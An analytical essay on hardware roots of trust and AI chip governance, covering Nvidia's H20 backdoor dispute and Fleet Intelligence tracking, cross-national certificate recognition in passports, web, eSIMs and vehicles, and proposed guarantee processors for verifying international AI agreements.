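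Nvidia's main example was the Clipper Chip, which the NSA promoted in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the American government a way to obtain the keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia distinguished this kind of built-in control from optional software that the customer manages, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. It said a kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

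Nobody outside Nvidia can fully confirm the denial. Nvidia had a strong reason to tell the truth, since discovery of a backdoor could ruin its foreign sales. But the denial covered only the chips as they were then, and American lawmakers wanted to change them.

The inquiry seems to have no published result, but by 12 August Chinese authorities had already sent notices to a range of companies advising them against buying the H20, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national-security work.

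### How Nvidia's optional tracking became compulsory

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can show customers where their chips are running. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software would do little to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. It also cannot disable chips, so, as Tom's Hardware noted, Nvidia could not use it to switch off any smuggled ones it found in China.

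Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. Nvidia says the agent can read the machine's condition but not change its settings, and has published the source code so customers can see what data the agent collects. The service checks a chip's firmware and settings by attestation, much as a verifier would check a TPM. Nvidia's online service compares the chip's signed measurements with reference values that Nvidia created, and the customer sees a pass or a fail.

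Nvidia therefore makes the chip, vouches for its key, defines what counts as a healthy chip and judges the result. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though it can also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200.

The signed evidence alone also does not prove a chip's location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's software estimates location from the chip's operating data and network delays. Someone who controls the server might be able to interfere with such an estimate unless the chip signs a fresh challenge and a trusted landmark times the reply.

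Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for more of its customers:

| Date | Who must use Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody |
| Early November 2026 | Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status, according to unnamed sources |
| 30 November 2026 | "Neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips |

Nvidia said the November requirement would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites, which could catch an operator who gives the software false information. Nvidia has not said how it will punish companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines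 attached*.

The compulsory version is meant to help customers produce evidence of compliance, and it is still not a remote switch. UDN's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Taiwanese news report, says that it is also not a GPS locator inside the chip and does not automatically send Nvidia data for catching smugglers. But the agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, so these limits offer limited comfort to a customer who distrusts Nvidia.

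### The bill and China's response in late 2026

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law but has not passed. The Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill by 11 November 2026, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not released the final text by the next day and still had to vote on it, but has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

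Eastland reports that the bill would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department accepts regular counts of chips in a warehouse or data centre as inventory monitoring, a manufacturer may not need to add anything to the chip. If the department requires signed replies from the chip, the manufacturer's keys become part of American export enforcement.

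China's recent complaints have focused on measures other than location tracking. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres and required licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times's *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

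On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. He was speaking about export controls in general. None of these statements mentions Fleet Intelligence, so they are poor evidence of how China will respond to compulsory tracking.

### Security, bargaining or help for Chinese chipmakers?

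The security concern has better support than the regulator's thin statement suggests. Foster had openly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from booting. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, also argued that the compulsory tracking in the Chip Security Act would create vulnerabilities that could compromise the systems using the chips. A ministry that runs important services on foreign chips has good reason to worry about a shutdown during a crisis, even if it thinks a shutdown is unlikely. The August notices fit this concern, because they were strictest for government and security work.

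The security case against the H20 itself is weaker because the United States had permitted its sale to China, so a report that an H20 was there would not have revealed a violation. As in the Micron case, the regulator published no technical details, so there is no public evidence for the accusation.

The case that China objected in order to bargain rests mostly on timing. The regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the H20 returned to the market, while the two countries were holding trade talks. China's commerce ministry had also denied asking for the chip's return. Both moves made China look less dependent on Nvidia, which is useful in a negotiation. The warning over remote access in November 2026 looks more clearly like bargaining. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks days before Xi Jinping was due to host Donald Trump at a summit, with a trade truce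 due to end in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). But that dispute was about renting chips, and it does not show why China objected to tracking 16 months earlier.

China also wanted its own chipmakers to grow. American officials strengthened this motive by saying publicly that selling the H20 could slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks. Every company that gave up the H20 was a possible customer for Huawei or another Chinese supplier. China's later limits on the more powerful H200 affected ordinary technology companies. Fear of remote shutdown is a less persuasive reason for restricting these companies than for restricting a ministry.

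China may also have objected because location verification would make it harder to smuggle chips to Chinese companies that badly want them, though its officials would be unlikely to admit this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but told Congress on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place. The bill would hurt Chinese buyers of smuggled chips even if the tracking function were perfectly secure.

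Most plausibly, Chinese security officials took the risk seriously, and economic and trade officials found it useful. Security alone explains the advice to government bodies fairly well, but it explains the timing of the summons and the later pressure on commercial buyers much less well. If China still refused a foreign chip after people it trusted had inspected it thoroughly, the more likely reason would be protection for domestic chipmakers.

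### Accepting chips whose keys a rival's company holds

Nvidia's conduct gives foreign buyers a reason for caution, even if everything it said about backdoors was true. In August 2025 it defended tracking software by saying customers could choose whether to use it. Fifteen months later, three days before its chief executive faced Congress, it removed that choice for some foreign customers. Nvidia did not break its promise about kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip. But the episode shows how quickly political pressure can change the terms on which a company uses its keys.

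Publishing the agent's source code solves only part of this problem. A Chinese engineer could read the code and confirm what the agent sends, but could not check who has access to Nvidia's root key or what instructions the American government might give the company. Nvidia could also change its reference values, so a chip that passed one day might fail the next even though it had not changed.

A system that only reports on chips can also become a form of control if a rule requires action on its reports. If a government required data centres to unplug any chip that failed Nvidia's check, a "fail" from Nvidia's service would put the chip out of use even without a kill switch. China would therefore have reason to object to a purely observational system if an American company alone judged the results and failure carried serious penalties. The United States would have the same reason to reject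 a system in which Huawei held the keys.

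## Can devices with different national roots of trust check each other?

Devices with different national roots of trust can check each other if each side accepts the other's certificate issuers. Software can read a foreign attestation and check that its signatures are correct, but it cannot verify that the issuer was honest. Rival states already accept each other's certificates at passport control, where the issuing government is seldom the one under suspicion. A certificate is much weaker evidence when its issuer is accountable to the party being checked.

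### Unreadable and unbelieved attestations

A check between two national systems can fail in two ways. The checker may lack the software to decode the attestation or verify its signature. A server without SM2 code, for example, cannot tell whether a TCM report is genuine. Or the checker may be able to verify every signature but not accept the root key at the top of the chain.

In both failures the checker rejects the device, but the remedies differ. Once a country has published its format and algorithms, a foreign programmer can make its attestations readable without anyone's permission. Getting them accepted requires a decision by someone with authority over the checker's list. Birkholz and colleagues similarly distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A checker can therefore refuse a well-made foreign chip or accept a bad one.

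### Making a foreign attestation readable

One remedy is to build both countries' algorithms into the device. A chip with both SM2 and ECDSA could sign whichever kind of report the checker asks for, using the parallel SM3 and SHA-256 registers that TPM 2.0 allows. The machine must record its measurements under both hash functions each time it starts. A forger has to break both signature algorithms if the checker requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if the checker accepts either.

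Each signing key also needs a certificate. A chip could hold an SM2 key certified in one country and an ECDSA key certified in another. Each checker could then read the chip's signatures and rely on an issuer it already accepts. However, each issuer must confirm that the key it certifies is inside the chip, which probably requires access to the factory. Two certificates also give one chip two identities, so an inspector who counts certificates could count the chip twice. Putting the same serial number in both would prevent that, as long as both issuers are honest.

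If the device supports only one country's algorithms, a gateway can verify its report and sign a new statement with a key that the foreign checker accepts. But whoever runs the gateway could approve reports that failed verification. To reduce this risk, the checker's own country can run the gateway, or the gateway can forward the original reports so that the checker can test some of them itself.

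Common formats would reduce the need for translation. The architecture by Birkholz and colleagues does not depend on any particular processor or protocol, and its five authors included employees of Intel, Microsoft and Huawei. A related draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2024), defines standard elements for a verifier's results, so a bank that deals with many kinds of device and verifier could apply one policy to all of them. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes "self-verifying" evidence, which might spare a checker from writing new software for every foreign format.

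None of these formats can give a verifier a reason to trust the issuer. According to an IETF draft, a verifier needs the device's evidence, endorsements, reference values and a policy for judging them. The endorsements come from someone who vouches for the device, usually its maker, because a device can't usefully vouch for itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a checker in country A wants to know what software a server in country B is running. The server's chip uses only SM2 and SM3, and B's national authority has certified the chip. The checker's software already supports both algorithms.

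| Step | Can the checker in A complete it alone? |
|---|---|
| 1. Send a new random challenge | Yes |
| 2. Decode the reply | Yes, if B has published the format |
| 3. Verify the SM2 signature and find the challenge in the reply | Yes |
| 4. Verify the signature on each certificate, up to B's root key | Yes |
| 5. Accept that the signing key exists only inside a genuine chip | **No, it must rely on B** |
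| 6. Look for the certificates on B's list of revoked ones | Yes, but it cannot tell whether the list is complete |
| 7. Compare the measurements with reference values | Yes for open-source software; closed firmware may require the maker's help |

After step 4, the checker has verified that the holder of a particular private key signed this challenge and that B's authority certified the key, but not where the key is.

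B's authority could therefore certify a key stored on a laptop instead of in a chip. The laptop's reply would pass the first four steps. It would also pass steps 6 and 7, because B would not revoke the certificate and the laptop could report whatever hashes the checker expected. A stronger signature algorithm would not prevent this.

### How one country can accept another's issuer

In cross-certification, country A's authority signs a certificate for country B's root key. Checkers that already trust A's root can then follow a chain of certificates from B's chip to B's root and on to A's. A can set an expiry date on the certificate or limit it to certain kinds of device. For recognition to work in both directions, B must also sign a certificate for A's root key.

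Two-way agreements become laborious as more countries join, since ten countries would need 45 of them, one for each pair. A shared list is simpler. One body collects the national roots, checks where they came from and signs the list. Everyone then has to trust that body, though each country can still refuse particular entries.

Cross-certificates and lists pass on a decision to accept an issuer, but they do not show whether its chips are secure. To help establish that, countries can agree to recognise each other's test laboratories. The best-known agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, has more than 30 members. China is not a member, and its encryption rules do not provide for foreign laboratories' results. Members generally have to accept each other's certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels.

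Laboratories also test sample chips, which can reveal a design flaw but cannot show that every later chip matches the sample or that the factory kept no copies of the keys.

Any of these arrangements needs a way to withdraw trust. An issuer normally publishes a signed list of revoked certificates, such as those for chips whose keys have leaked. An issuer that is unwilling to report its own failures may leave certificates off the list. A can keep its own blocklist or stop trusting B's root altogether, but if hospitals or banks in A depend on chips that B has certified, A may hesitate to reject all those chips at once.

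### Electronic passports

Passports are the best example of rival states accepting each other's roots. The chip in an electronic passport stores the holder's details and photograph, and the issuing state signs this data. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the border system verifies the signature, then traces the signing certificate to the issuing country's root. It also checks that none of the certificates is on a current revocation list.

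Passports have no world root above the national ones. *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) describes a "sovereign" framework that states manage themselves. Each state is supposed to have a single root for its passports, which ties trust in that root directly to the state. ICAO considers this much simpler than the system for websites, where one country may have many competing issuers.

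Delivering a root certificate for the first time is the delicate step, because a border system that accepts a false root will accept any passport signed under it. States can deliver the certificate in person or by diplomatic pouch. They can also email it if the recipient confirms it by a separate route, such as comparing the file's hash with a printed copy sent by diplomatic mail.

ICAO's Public Key Directory distributes signing certificates, revocation lists and "master lists", which ICAO's *What is a Master List?* defines as lists of national roots that a state has compiled and signed. ICAO also publishes its own master list. Identity Week's *ICAO takes steps to strengthen global border management and security* quotes Fang Liu, then ICAO's secretary general, as saying that member states had personally delivered every certificate on it. A country that relies on someone else's master list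 has to trust whoever compiled it, and participants are free to leave roots out of their lists.

According to ICAO, the directory had 107 participants by September 2025. China joined in 2008 and sits on the directory's board alongside the United States and Japan. Russia and Iran are also participants. Depositing the roots centrally takes 107 deliveries, instead of the 11,342 (107 × 106) needed if each participant had to deliver its root to all the others.

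Recognition works for passports because every state wants its own citizens to travel easily, and because accepting another state's root commits it to very little. The signature shows that B's government issued the passport and that nobody has altered it. B's government is the natural authority on what it issued. An officer can accept the signature and still question the traveller or refuse entry.

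But a passport with a valid signature can still contain false details. In 2018 Britain charged two men over the nerve agent attack in Salisbury and identified them as Russian military intelligence officers. They had entered the country on genuine Russian passports, under names police believed were false. A signature check cannot detect such a passport, because it comes from the real issuer.

### Web certificates and CNNIC

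A web browser comes with a list of issuers whose website certificates it accepts. Until 2015, the major browsers' lists included the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), overseen by a Chinese regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

CNNIC gave a customer a test intermediate certificate, valid for two weeks, that could be used to issue certificates for any website. According to Mozilla (2015), which makes the Firefox browser, the customer loaded it into a firewall that intercepted encrypted traffic. When someone on the customer's network visited other sites, the firewall produced false certificates for those sites. Barnes (2015) told Mozilla's security forum in *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC* that some were for Google's domains.

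Mozilla's rules required issuers either to place technical limits on such certificates or to disclose them and have them audited. Mozilla's full report found that CNNIC had also broken its own published practices. CNNIC replied that the certificate was only for testing, and that it had planned to make the necessary changes at its next audit in April.

Mozilla stopped accepting certificates that CNNIC issued on or after 1 April 2015. It kept accepting older ones, so existing customers' websites did not stop working immediately. But issuers date their own certificates, so CNNIC could have backdated new ones. Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* explains that Mozilla therefore asked for a list of all the valid certificates and reserved the right to act if an unlisted one appeared. CNNIC could reapply after taking further steps. Google also withdrew its trust in CNNIC's roots.

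Some people in the industry saw a double standard. Wang (2015), of the Chinese issuer WoSign, complained that Comodo and TurkTrust had also issued bad certificates for Google and kept their roots. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, replied that Mozilla's report made clear what was unique about CNNIC's case. Browser makers had also treated the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI more mildly, limiting it to French domains after someone used one of its intermediate certificates for interception.

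These comparisons leave some room to suspect that nationality mattered, but later decisions suggest that it was not the main reason. In 2016 browser makers began withdrawing trust from WoSign after Mozilla found that it had backdated certificates. By the end of 2018 they had also dropped Symantec, an American company that had been one of the world's largest issuers.

CNNIC lost recognition because it broke published rules, and the browser makers could act quickly because they controlled their own lists. Each false certificate was also proof of a violation, because Google knew it had not asked for any of them. If an issuer certified a chip that did not exist, nobody would be in Google's position to recognize the certificate as false and complain.

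### eSIMs

An eSIM is a chip built into a phone. It replaces the removable SIM card and can download a mobile subscription. Before a download, the chip and the operator's server check each other's certificates. In most of the world, those certificates come from issuers accredited by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. GSMA's *eSIM CI Registration Criteria* (2019) notes that there is no trust path between issuers in different systems.

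China has its own eSIM certificate system. *eSIM 产业发展研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, says that the Chinese and overseas systems run independently and that phones sold in China must contain a Chinese root. *eUICC Certificate Issuers (CIs)*, a list kept by the open-source telecoms project Osmocom, includes four Chinese issuers. One is a test laboratory, and the others belong to the three big operators.

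Manufacturers get around the split by putting both systems in one phone. A developer on the Osmocom mailing list (2024) wrote that the eSIM specifications explicitly allow several roots in one chip, and that he had made such chips. A foreign model cannot get a Chinese eSIM, but CAICT says that a phone sold in China can use eSIMs abroad if it also contains a GSMA certificate.

Even with both certificates, a phone's owner cannot choose freely between operators. Chinese operators require phones to block downloads from foreign operators while the phone is in mainland China, and from Chinese operators while it is abroad. Only the chip's manufacturer can add roots, so owners cannot add their own.

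The two systems are less divided over chips. In November 2025 a Chinese eSIM chip, the TMC-E9, passed the GSMA's security certification, according to GSMA's *Industry's Fastest* (2025). CAICT reports that overseas phone shipments of these chips had passed ten million by the end of the year. So foreign operators will rely on a Chinese-made chip once it has a certificate from the system they already use.

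The double certificate works because phone makers want to sell in both markets and are willing to meet both sets of rules. Neither system has to trust the other's issuers. A double certificate would be much harder to arrange if a manufacturer, or its government, refused to let a foreign body certify its chips.

### Vehicles

Some cars exchange radio messages about their position, speed and hazards ahead. They sign the messages so that an outsider cannot easily invent an accident. North America, Europe and China have separate certificate systems for this, which Chen (2026), in *Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI*, compares:

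| | North America | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default signature | ECDSA on the P-256 curve | ECDSA on a Brainpool curve | SM2 |
| Default hash | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | SM3 |
| Default certificate | Implicit: the checker calculates the car's public key | Explicit: contains the public key | Explicit |

The formats have nevertheless converged. The American standard added SM2, SM3 and SM4 in 2022, and China's message format is based on the American one. Chen found the certificate formats fully compatible and ran all three systems on the same model of in-car unit. On a laptop, SM2 signatures took longer to create than ECDSA signatures but about the same time to verify. A carmaker could therefore solve most of the reading problem with software.

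Countries have been slower to agree on which certificate issuers to trust, even when they are neighbours. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments*, published in July 2025 by 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, reported that the United States and Canada had no common policy for certificate issuers. A few providers had written their own policies, but these were incomplete.

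The standards provide for one system to recognise another's root. ISO/TC 204's *Interoperability Strategies* describes an American standard under which a local system keeps a list of the roots it accepts, including roots from other jurisdictions. The Chinese standard in Code of China's *GB/T 45112-2024 LTE-based vehicular communication* (2024) has a chapter on mutual trust between certificate systems, which covers lists of trusted roots and checks for misbehaviour in other trusted systems. Neither document requires a country to accept another's issuer, and there is little commercial pressure to do so because cars rarely drive between China and America.

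According to *Security Certificate Management System for V2V Communication in China*, Chinese vehicles learn which roots to trust through a separate channel, while the American system lets a group of electors add or remove roots. Each elector has its own key, and a vehicle accepts a change when enough electors have signed it. An international system could choose electors from several countries, so that no government could add or remove a root alone.

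### When the device's owner is the suspect

These systems differ in who might cheat and who would notice:

| System | Who might want to cheat | Who might notice a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Passports | A traveller, or occasionally a state | An officer who questions the traveller |
| Websites | Someone intercepting traffic | The real owner of the site |
| eSIMs | Someone stealing a phone number | The subscriber or the operator |
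| Vehicles | Someone sending false warnings | Other cars whose sensors disagree |
| A foreign computer under inspection | Its owner, perhaps with its government's help | Possibly nobody |

In most of these cases, a false certificate harms both the person relying on it and someone else who has reason to complain, such as a bank that wants its customers to reach its real website. The owner of a computer under inspection, however, may want a false report to succeed, and so would not complain about it.

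The owner also physically holds the chip and has unlimited time to attack it. CAICT describes a vulnerability, disclosed in 2025, that let attackers extract private keys from Kigen's eSIM chips, and says it affected tens of millions of devices. An owner who had extracted a chip's key could use it until the issuer revoked the certificate, and would have no reason to report the extraction.

Attestation also covers only the machines that reply. An owner could present ten servers that pass and do the forbidden work on an eleventh. An inspector who does not know the eleventh exists would not notice that its reply is missing.

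Whether a national root helps depends on whom the checker suspects. If a company in country B is breaking rules that B's government wants to enforce, B's root may be very useful, because the government can inspect the factory, punish a dishonest manufacturer and revoke certificates. But if the government itself is cheating, or protecting the company, a certificate from its root is no better evidence than the government's own assurance.

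A would then need evidence that B does not control. Inspectors from both countries could watch the factory generate keys inside the chips, then take some chips at random for testing. B could also enter every certificate in a public log, and A's checkers could reject any missing from it. If the log listed 120,000 chips but the factory could have made only 100,000, at least 20,000 certificates would be false. A would need to estimate the factory's output using a source other than B, such as records of the factory's purchases of foreign parts.

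## Would certified AI hardware split along national lines?

Certified AI hardware would probably split along national lines if it relied on keys inside the AI chips, because China and the United States would each have to let the other's organisations vouch for chips and, in some designs, stop them. Under a certified-hardware regime, powerful AI could run only on chips certified to enforce agreed rules or report compliance with them. A split would do less harm if inspectors and outside devices did most of the checking, because those methods depend much less on who made the chip. No such regime exists, and most of the hardware for one is still being designed.

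### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want computers to run powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets agreed safety rules. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher. Their scheme works like this:

1. People write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must and must not do.
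2. A developer, probably with help from AI, writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The chip checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

They call the condition in step 3 a "provable contract" and a chip that enforces such a contract "provably compliant hardware". Another contract would set out how people may change the rules, for example by a defined vote. They also call for a global standard for such hardware. Without one, a developer could run a rejected program on an uncertified chip.

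Mathematical proofs suit rival states unusually well because they are easy to check, even when they are extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. China and the United States could each write their own checker and get the same answer, without trusting the company or AI that found the proof. AI has also become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so this part of the plan looks more practical than it did then.

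Writing the specification is harder because nobody knows how to formally state "don't drive humanity extinct", although it is fairly easy to do so for a rule like "nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials". Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the approved programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so someone would first have to convert what those systems have learned into ordinary code.

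A proof also applies to a mathematical model of the chip, which the physical chip may not match. The claim that such hardware would make violations physically impossible is therefore too strong. The paper's list of open problems includes an attack that uses a hidden capacitor, a tiny part that stores charge. A rarely used instruction adds a little charge each time it runs, until the capacitor opens a backdoor. The proof would still be valid, but the chip would break the rules, so rival states would still have to trust the factory.

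### Guarantee processors

A guarantee processor is a less radical idea, because it works with ordinary AI programs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small security processor placed between an AI chip and its outside connections. It can read all data entering or leaving the AI chip, and it encrypts and signs data. Both chips sit inside a sealed enclosure. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work.

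The guarantee processor's basic function is attestation. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computation used to train any one AI model. The guarantee processors in a data centre could add up the calculations their chips performed and sign a statement that the total was below the limit, without revealing the total or anything else about the model.

The processor can also enforce rules, as China's TPCM does for ordinary computers. For example, it could block a large training run that lacked approval. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules; it could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

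If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

But the design allows another kind of remote shutdown. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. Whoever signed the updates could then stop every chip by not signing the next one.

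A simpler licensing circuit has the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design by Petrie that needs only about 9,000 logic gates. A regulator periodically renews the chip's licence, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence expires. The factory writes the regulator's public key into permanent memory, so the owner could not switch to another regulator. The circuit also checks ECDSA signatures, so it could not verify a licence signed with China's SM2. The design deliberately includes the kind of remote shutdown that China feared in Nvidia's H20.

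Both proposals require rival states to trust several things in common:

| | Provably compliant hardware | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | A formal specification | Claims to report, or rules to enforce |
| The checking software | A short proof checker | Open-source firmware |
| The physical parts | A chip that matches its mathematical model | A processor and enclosure that match the reviewed design |
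| Control over changes | Whoever can amend the contract | Whoever signs updates |

Openness helps most with the software, because each country can inspect and test the code. It helps less with the physical parts and hardly at all with control over changes, which depends on political power.

### Four routes to a processor that rivals could trust

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how states might come to trust the same device. They expect that an international body would start with a temporary standard based on existing technology and then use some mix of four approaches.

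Reviewing an existing design is probably the quickest approach. But commercial security chips are often tied closely to their maker's other products, and companies in a hurry to sell them may not test them thoroughly. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Even these could contain a subtle weakness, so reviewers would ask for the reason behind every design choice. That test would have worked well on Dual_EC_DRBG, because its designers refused to explain where one of its constants came from.

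**Designing a new one together.** Engineers from both sides would have to justify their choices to each other as they made them, which would leave less room for a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure in particular may need this approach, because physical security is harder to verify than software. But the process would be slow, and each side would learn a lot about how the other attacks and defends hardware.

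Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor, and every device contains both. If the two processors' outputs do not match, the device locks down.

Two blocs could make the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a good reason to build enclosures that the other cannot open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to restrict the other's chips.

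Different parts could follow different routes. Two countries might review an existing processor design, for example, but develop the enclosure together.

A sound design is useful only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors from each bloc watch production, that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and that chips go to testing laboratories at random. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests, including detailed images of its circuits. If they sample a fraction p of the devices and n devices are compromised, then:

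chance of sampling at least one compromised device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Chance of sampling at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling therefore exposes large frauds well but often misses small ones. Breaking a limit on training would take many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful AI model might take only one. The figures also assume that the laboratory recognises every compromised device it examines.

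### What two processors can prevent

The two-processor design is the most interesting of the four for China and the United States because neither has to trust the other's chipmakers to obey the rules. Suppose countries A and B agree to ban a certain kind of training run. Each AI chip passes its data through a processor made by A and another made by B, and a run goes ahead only if both processors allow it.

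| A's processor | B's processor | Forbidden run | Permitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as specified | Works as specified | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| Rigged to allow everything | Works as specified | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| Rigged to block on command | Works as specified | Stopped | Stopped whenever A chooses |
| Rigged to allow everything | Rigged to allow everything | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

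One uncompromised processor is enough to stop a forbidden run. Aarne and Petrie add that countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

But if the device locks down whenever the processors' outputs differ, either maker can stop a permitted run by making its own processor give a wrong answer. It could prepare this in advance with a hidden trigger, such as a date or a particular pattern of data. The design prevents secret cheating, but it may give each bloc a kill switch in the other's data centres.

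If a run needs approval from k of n processors, each from a different maker, any k makers acting together can let a forbidden run through, and any n − k + 1 can block a permitted one. Raising k therefore makes forbidden runs harder to approve but permitted runs easier to block.

| Approval needed from | Makers needed to allow a forbidden run | Makers needed to block a permitted run |
|---|---|---|
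| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |

With only two makers, no rule protects against both dangers. A third maker would solve this in theory, but only if it were independent of both blocs. China might reasonably doubt that a European chipmaker could resist American pressure, given how far American export controls already reach.

Mutual dependence could discourage abuse. If every advanced AI chip contained both processors, a country that shut down its rival's data centres could expect the same in return. This deterrent is weaker when one side depends on AI chips much more than the other. It also works badly in a war, when a country might accept losing its own AI chips to disable the enemy's.

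Accidental faults would also trigger lockdowns. If each processor gave one wrong output every ten years, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and 200,000 guarantee processors would have about 20,000 lockdowns a year, or 55 a day. Someone would need the power to restart the chips, and that person could also restart one that had locked down for a good reason.

Aarne and Petrie leave the engineering details for later work, including one that affects certificates. Digital signatures such as SM2 and ECDSA normally use a new random number each time, so two processors working correctly would produce different signatures for the same message. The device would therefore have to compare the processors' messages before signing. Each processor could then sign with its own key, and each country could check the signature from the processor it made without having to accept the other country's certificates.

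The part that compares the two outputs still needs protection that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. They expect the duplication to be affordable if it raises the cost of security from, say, 5% of the AI chip's cost to 10%.

### The untrusted supply chain

All these designs run into the same difficulty, which is that a country may be unable to tell whether a finished chip matches its plans. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the options and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

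| Layer | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip's designer and factory |
| Taps on the network between chips | Separate devices that both sides have examined |
| Sensors, such as power meters | The sensors, and a trusted place to analyse the data |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who are willing to report violations |
| Interviews | Staff who cannot lie successfully |
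| Intelligence agencies | Each country's own spies and satellites |

Only the first depends on keys and circuits inside the AI chip. Baker and colleagues say it could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they list untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems. One unsolved research problem they identify is how to scan a chip's physical layout and confirm that it matches the published design.

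A scan may also miss some tampering. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined the known defences and found that no single one is enough. An attacker could hide a weakness in a block of circuitry that the designer licensed from another company. A factory could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which alters how they behave but can leave the layout looking the same. Someone could also swap the piece of silicon inside a chip's package, and a software update cannot repair any of these changes.

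The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reached similar conclusions in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The report assumes that the party trying to cheat is a well-funded government. Scher and Thiergart say that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand such an attacker, and that most of the methods they describe need years of research. They are more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

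The concentration of chipmaking helps mainly with counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could watch so few factories fairly easily. But China is building up its own chip industry, and each side may regard the other's factories as untrusted suppliers.

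### Checking without trusting the chipmaker

Inspectors are the most established alternative. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say that countries could start inspections immediately, but that checking a chip's location remotely probably requires more secure chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include checks built into the chip.

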